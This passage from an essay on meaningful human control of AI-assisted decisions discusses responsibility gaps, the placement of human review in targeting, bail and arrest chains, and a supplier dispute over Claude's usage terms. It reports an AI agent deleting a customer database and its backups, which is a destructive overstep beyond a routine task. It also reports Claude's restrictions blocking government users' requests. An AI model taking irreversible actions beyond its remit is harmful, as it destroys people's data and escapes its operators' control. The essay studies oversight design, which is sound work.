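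The deletion of Jer Crane's database also fails the tracking condition. Crane wanted the agent to do a routine job in a test environment, but it would have issued the same command whether the data belonged to the test or to his customers. It is less clear whether the case fails the tracing condition. Crane didn't know that one command could also destroy the backups, while Railway knew how it stored them but not what his agent was about to do. The condition requires only that somebody be *in a position* to understand, though, and Crane could perhaps have found out by asking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to make such checks and designers have a duty not to make them unduly difficult.

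### Who owns a recommended decision?

A decision can satisfy both conditions and still not really belong to the person who makes it. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a recruiter, Susan, who lets a program rank her applicants without knowing how it weighs experience against education or diversity. She makes the final choice, but it reflects values she never considered. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*, which is separate from the question of whom to blame. There may be no error, and the program's weighting might even match Susan's own values, but if the match is a coincidence, she can't claim the decision as an expression of her judgement.

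The bail office's filter has such a value hidden in it. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, three in four people who score exactly 0.75 would flee. An office that starts arresting at that score therefore treats one needless arrest as three times as bad as failing to arrest someone who would flee, and the officer who approves an arrest applies that ratio without having seen it. With a threshold of 0.9, the ratio would be nine to one.

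Zeiser proposes three remedies. Decision-makers could learn which values the tool contains and endorse them, adjust the tool to their own values, or use a tool that supplies only facts and leaves the values to them. The third would not fully separate facts from values, because even a bare risk score depends on choices about what to count as reoffending and whose records to use.

Someone may still own such decisions despite the objection. If the head of the bail office chose 0.75 after thinking about needless arrests, she owns that part of the decision, though she never sees the man's name. If she left the vendor's default in place, perhaps nobody in the office does. Zeiser accepts that ownership comes in degrees and that people always borrow some judgements, such as when they rely on a scientific study. A sentence on the officer's screen about the three-to-one ratio would give the officer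 a chance to disagree with it, though the decision still wouldn't be wholly the officer's.

A different problem, which Kozlovski (2025) raises in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that reasons often don't single out one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A system that recommends which of two patients should get an organ may face the same situation. It can't track the balance of reasons if that balance doesn't favour either patient, and giving each reason a precise weight would impose a ranking that the reasons don't support.

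Kozlovski examines three proposals: tracking only good reasons, setting moral boundaries in advance, and ranking reasons by how directly they bear on the system's behaviour. None of them removes the difficulty, which also weakens tracing. Even if the system gives one patient's age as the reason for its recommendation, the doctor can't explain why age outweighed everything in the other patient's favour. She may also hesitate to contest a recommendation that is as reasonable as the alternative.

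This matters less for the harms discussed here than for organ transplants. The balance of reasons did not favour bombing a school full of children or jailing Angela Lipps for someone else's fraud. Kozlovski allows that, for assigning blame, it may be enough to know that a decision didn't rest on clearly bad reasons. The problem does arise when officers choose which of many lawful targets to strike first. The software could then show that several options are defensible and leave a named person to commit to one, which would also meet part of Zeiser's objection. This approach would be burdensome if most decisions were like this.

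Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, doubts that approving a target counts as judgement. The law of war often requires an assessment of context, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. A targeting system instead finds features that occur together in its data and produces a profile ready for attack. Villar argues that the person who approves the profile doesn't see the circumstances needed to interpret it. She concludes that decision support can undermine judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does, while appearing more legitimate because a person approved the target.

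Villar makes an exception for tools that only present information. Distinguishing these from tools that make recommendations is useful, but it probably matters more whether the approver has the time and evidence to check the output. An officer who relied on a plain map that labelled the school as part of a naval base would have made the same mistake, even though the map recommended nothing. An officer with a recommendation, a current photograph and twenty minutes can still exercise judgement. Villar is right about an approver who has only the profile, and high volume tends to put approvers in that position.

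An approver like that may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator of an automated system protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant control may be unfair, and hard to do in court. A requirement to "keep a human in the loop" can therefore make things worse if it puts a person's name on record without giving her real control.

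### Is there a responsibility gap?

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* sets out the two premises of the usual argument for a responsibility gap. The first is that some AI systems are so autonomous that neither their designers nor their users have enough control or knowledge to be responsible for what the systems do. The second is that the systems can't be responsible either. If both premises are true, nobody is responsible, even for a severe and unjustified harm.

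*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* rejects the premise about machines and argues that some could deserve blame. Even if this is true, it offers little to someone who has lost a child or spent months in jail. A court can't make a program pay compensation, and an organisation would willingly let its software take the blame.

Others think the premise about people is false. Kozlovski lists the philosophers Daniel Tigard, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp among those who dispute the responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that a harm is either blameless, as some accidents are, or indirectly the fault of those who designed, made or regulated the machine. They think the real problem is a lack of control, and that people should fix that instead of looking for a new kind of culprit.

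The documented cases mostly support those who deny that there is a responsibility gap. At Minab and in the New York office, people had the authority to prevent the harm, though it is hard to establish what each of them knew. Secrecy and missing records can make it impossible to identify who was responsible, but this is not a gap in the philosophers' sense, because someone was still responsible. Denying the gap can be falsely reassuring, however. If twelve people were each slightly careless, and each had a fair excuse, a victim may not care much whether philosophers call the result a gap. Having someone to blame also doesn't show that anyone had a good chance to stop the harm, and it is more useful to arrange for that chance in advance.

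### At the end, at every link or at the start

One option is to require human control at the last point before the harm becomes irreversible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, who want a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The best argument for this is that a check at the end can catch errors from anywhere earlier in the chain, including errors nobody foresaw. The person checking can also use the latest information, such as whether a school is occupied at that hour.

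The main weakness of requiring human control at the end of the chain is that the person there often has the least time and the most filtered evidence. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", and that focusing on the end of the process draws attention away from how the data was prepared. If every document the approver at Minab saw came from the same entry, a stricter approval requirement would have changed little, but a requirement to obtain new evidence, such as a satellite image from that week, could have changed the outcome.

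If human control is required at every link, nobody needs to know in advance which check will fail. This also removes the excuse that checking was someone else's job. However, attention is limited. The twenty reviewers in the earlier example had 14.4 minutes for each case. If the same people had to staff six links, they would have 2.4 minutes for each case at each link, and six hurried readings of a faulty record may catch no more than a single reading would. People may also check less carefully because they know that five colleagues will look. This option also spends as much effort on a relay that forwards a message as on the point where somebody could open the court's file.

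A third possibility is to require human control in design, data and procurement. Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how NATO forces choose targets, regards control as distributed among the many people who plan, check and carry out an attack. Bode cites Ekelhof's work with Giacomo Persi Paoli among models that extend control over a system's whole life, from research and testing to use and retirement. The case for starting early is strong when one mistake affects many later decisions, as the wrong entry for the school did.

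But early control can't anticipate every situation. The commander at Barisha could not have learned from any database who was in the car. Distributing control can also give each person an excuse, with designers relying on testers, testers on trainers and trainers on commanders. Tracing helps with this because it requires at least one person to have both the technical understanding and the responsibility. An army could, for example, name an officer who must certify what a targeting system does and doesn't check, and give that officer the power to withdraw the system.

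### When a supplier sets the limits

Suppliers can also exercise control through their terms of use. A supplier knows its product's failures better than most customers do, and it can build some limits into the software. Its terms may also restrict uses that the law permits or doesn't clearly cover. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how effective such terms are.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in a court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days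 to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war on Iran began.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

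Anthropic challenged parallel measures in two courts, with opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company and permanently blocked the measures. She called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that, in her view, the Pentagon was responding to public criticism and not to a credible threat. More important here, the military remained free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

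On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc writes that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The court held that balancing the competing risks was up to the President and Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War.

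Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

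The Pentagon has a serious argument that the government should decide, rather than a supplier. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander who depends on software needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through an operation. But the refusals that worried the court show that a supplier's limits can be an effective check, and the law of war has few others that work before a strike.

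The main weakness of suppliers' terms is that a customer can replace the supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Anthropic for its classified work. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon wouldn't have to keep a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It would have less choice if every supplier insisted on the same terms, but each supplier could win a contract by relaxing them.

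The disputed ban on fully autonomous warfare would also probably not have applied at Minab, because software that recommends a building to a person who then approves the strike is not fully autonomous. Villar criticizes Anthropic's position for seeming to treat the presence of a human approver as the central safeguard. A supplier could write better terms, for instance by forbidding recommendations based on records that nobody has verified within a year, but it would need a way to check whether a secretive customer complied.

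### A rule that ignores the number of links

None of the four places is right for every chain, so it may be better to specify how strong human control must be and then choose a location that provides it. One possible rule is that, however many links the chain has, control must be stronger when the harm is more severe, when it is harder to undo, and when fewer independent points remain where the chain can be stopped.

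Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong, and an authority sets a limit on how many wrong ones may end in irreversible harm. A check at a given point must then have a pass rate of at most

limit ÷ (wrong recommendations × pass rate of the later stops)

If the limit is one wrongful arrest every five days, or 0.2 a day, and a later independent stop passes 20% of errors, the check may pass 0.2 ÷ (10 × 0.2) = 0.1. It therefore has to catch 90%. The required performance rises quickly when the later stop isn't independent or the harm is worse:

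| Limit | Later stop | Errors the check must catch |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongful arrest in 5 days | Independent, catches 80% | 90% |
| One wrongful arrest in 5 days | Reads the same record, catches none | 98% |
| One wrongful strike in 100 days | Independent, catches 80% | 99.5% |
| One wrongful strike in 100 days | Reads the same record, catches none | 99.9% |

Human reviewers are unlikely to catch 99.9% of errors in a thousand cases a day. If they catch 80% and no reliable check follows, the limit for strikes allows 0.05 wrong recommendations a day. At the same error rate, that means only five recommendations a day, right or wrong. The rule can therefore imply that an organisation should act on fewer recommendations, an option often overlooked in debates about where to place human control.

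In the Minab case, the rule conflicts with the intuition that distance reduces responsibility. The database entry was many steps from the missiles, but hardly any later step brought in independent evidence, so either the entry needed strong control or the planners needed to add an independent check. In Lipps's case, a comparison with the bank's footage before the arrest would have been such a check. Because the harm of detention grows each day, the rule would also require a quick hearing after the arrest. The archive agent could list and measure folders freely, but the rule would require human control just before an irreversible deletion.

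In the case of the false murder tip, a spam filter and a vetting centre stood between the model and the detectives. The people who set up the test should not have counted on either, since nothing suggests they knew how well these checks worked. However, if no developer could count on later checks without knowing how well they worked, the maker of a general-purpose model would have to treat every answer as though it might kill someone. It seems fairer to place the main duty on whoever connects the output to an irreversible action, and to require the developer to disclose known failures so that whoever makes that connection can judge what checks are needed.

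An organisation could also cheat by listing stops that exist only on paper. To prevent this, a stop should count only if tests with planted errors show that it works, both alone and together with the others. Somebody must still choose the limits, which is the kind of value-judgement Zeiser wants people to take responsibility for. Few legislatures or ministers would want to publish a limit such as "one wrongful strike in 100 days", perhaps because it would make their responsibility very visible.

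The hardest case for the rule is when waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The commander at Barisha had soldiers to protect. Requiring near certainty before firing may save farm workers on one night but lead to soldiers' deaths on another, and the calculation has to include both.

### Speed, and machines as checks

Military officers may object that review slows a force down, and that a slower force loses. This objection is most convincing in missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a civilian parallel, the collision-avoidance systems that aircraft use to coordinate evasive manoeuvres with one another. The standard policy is to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, though a pilot can override it. Requiring human approval before each manoeuvre would not make passengers safer, so human control consists mainly of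 testing the system and deciding beforehand when to rely on it.

Speed is a much weaker reason to skip checks when the target is a building, which can't move. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that care also makes a force more effective, since every mistaken strike uses up resources meant for a real target. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification accounted for half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Better intelligence might have produced both improvements, so this doesn't prove that extra review makes a force more effective, but it is evidence against the assumption that care makes missions less successful.

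Machines may also catch what people miss, and the rule doesn't require every stop to be made by a person. A program that compares a target list with last week's satellite images could be a better independent check than a second tired officer. Tracing would still require someone who knows what the program can't detect and has the authority to act on its warnings. It is also hard to use famous accidents to choose between people and machines. Crootof blames the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 on a crew that trusted a wrong label from the ship's combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues report that the system was right and the crew rejected it.

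### Repairing the institution

Crootof argues more broadly that the Pentagon's procedures need fixing more than its AI does. American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. She attributes both errors to operators who read ambiguous information as proof of what they expected. After 2022 the department hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and wrote a formal policy, but it scrapped that work under Hegseth. She also thinks private companies are poorly placed to act as a check on the military because they earn money by promising that their products work, and she regards Anthropic's public refusal as a warning rather than a reassurance.

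The evidence from Minab and the New York detentions fits this view well. In New York, even a perfect risk score would not have helped anyone the office had already decided to hold. But software can still make a bad procedure more harmful, because a careless office can do far more damage when a system lets it process a thousand cases a day instead of ten. Crootof herself expects AI to multiply old errors as well as create new ones.

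Any of the four placements needs an institution with staff who have time to check and superiors who accept a refusal. But a later defence secretary can abolish that institution. Crootof therefore proposes permanent mechanisms to compensate civilians for accidents in war, even if nobody has committed a crime. Such payments would give an armed force a continuing reason to count its mistakes, and a family could claim without first proving which link in the chain had failed. However, the state would have to agree to pay and admit that it carried out the strike.
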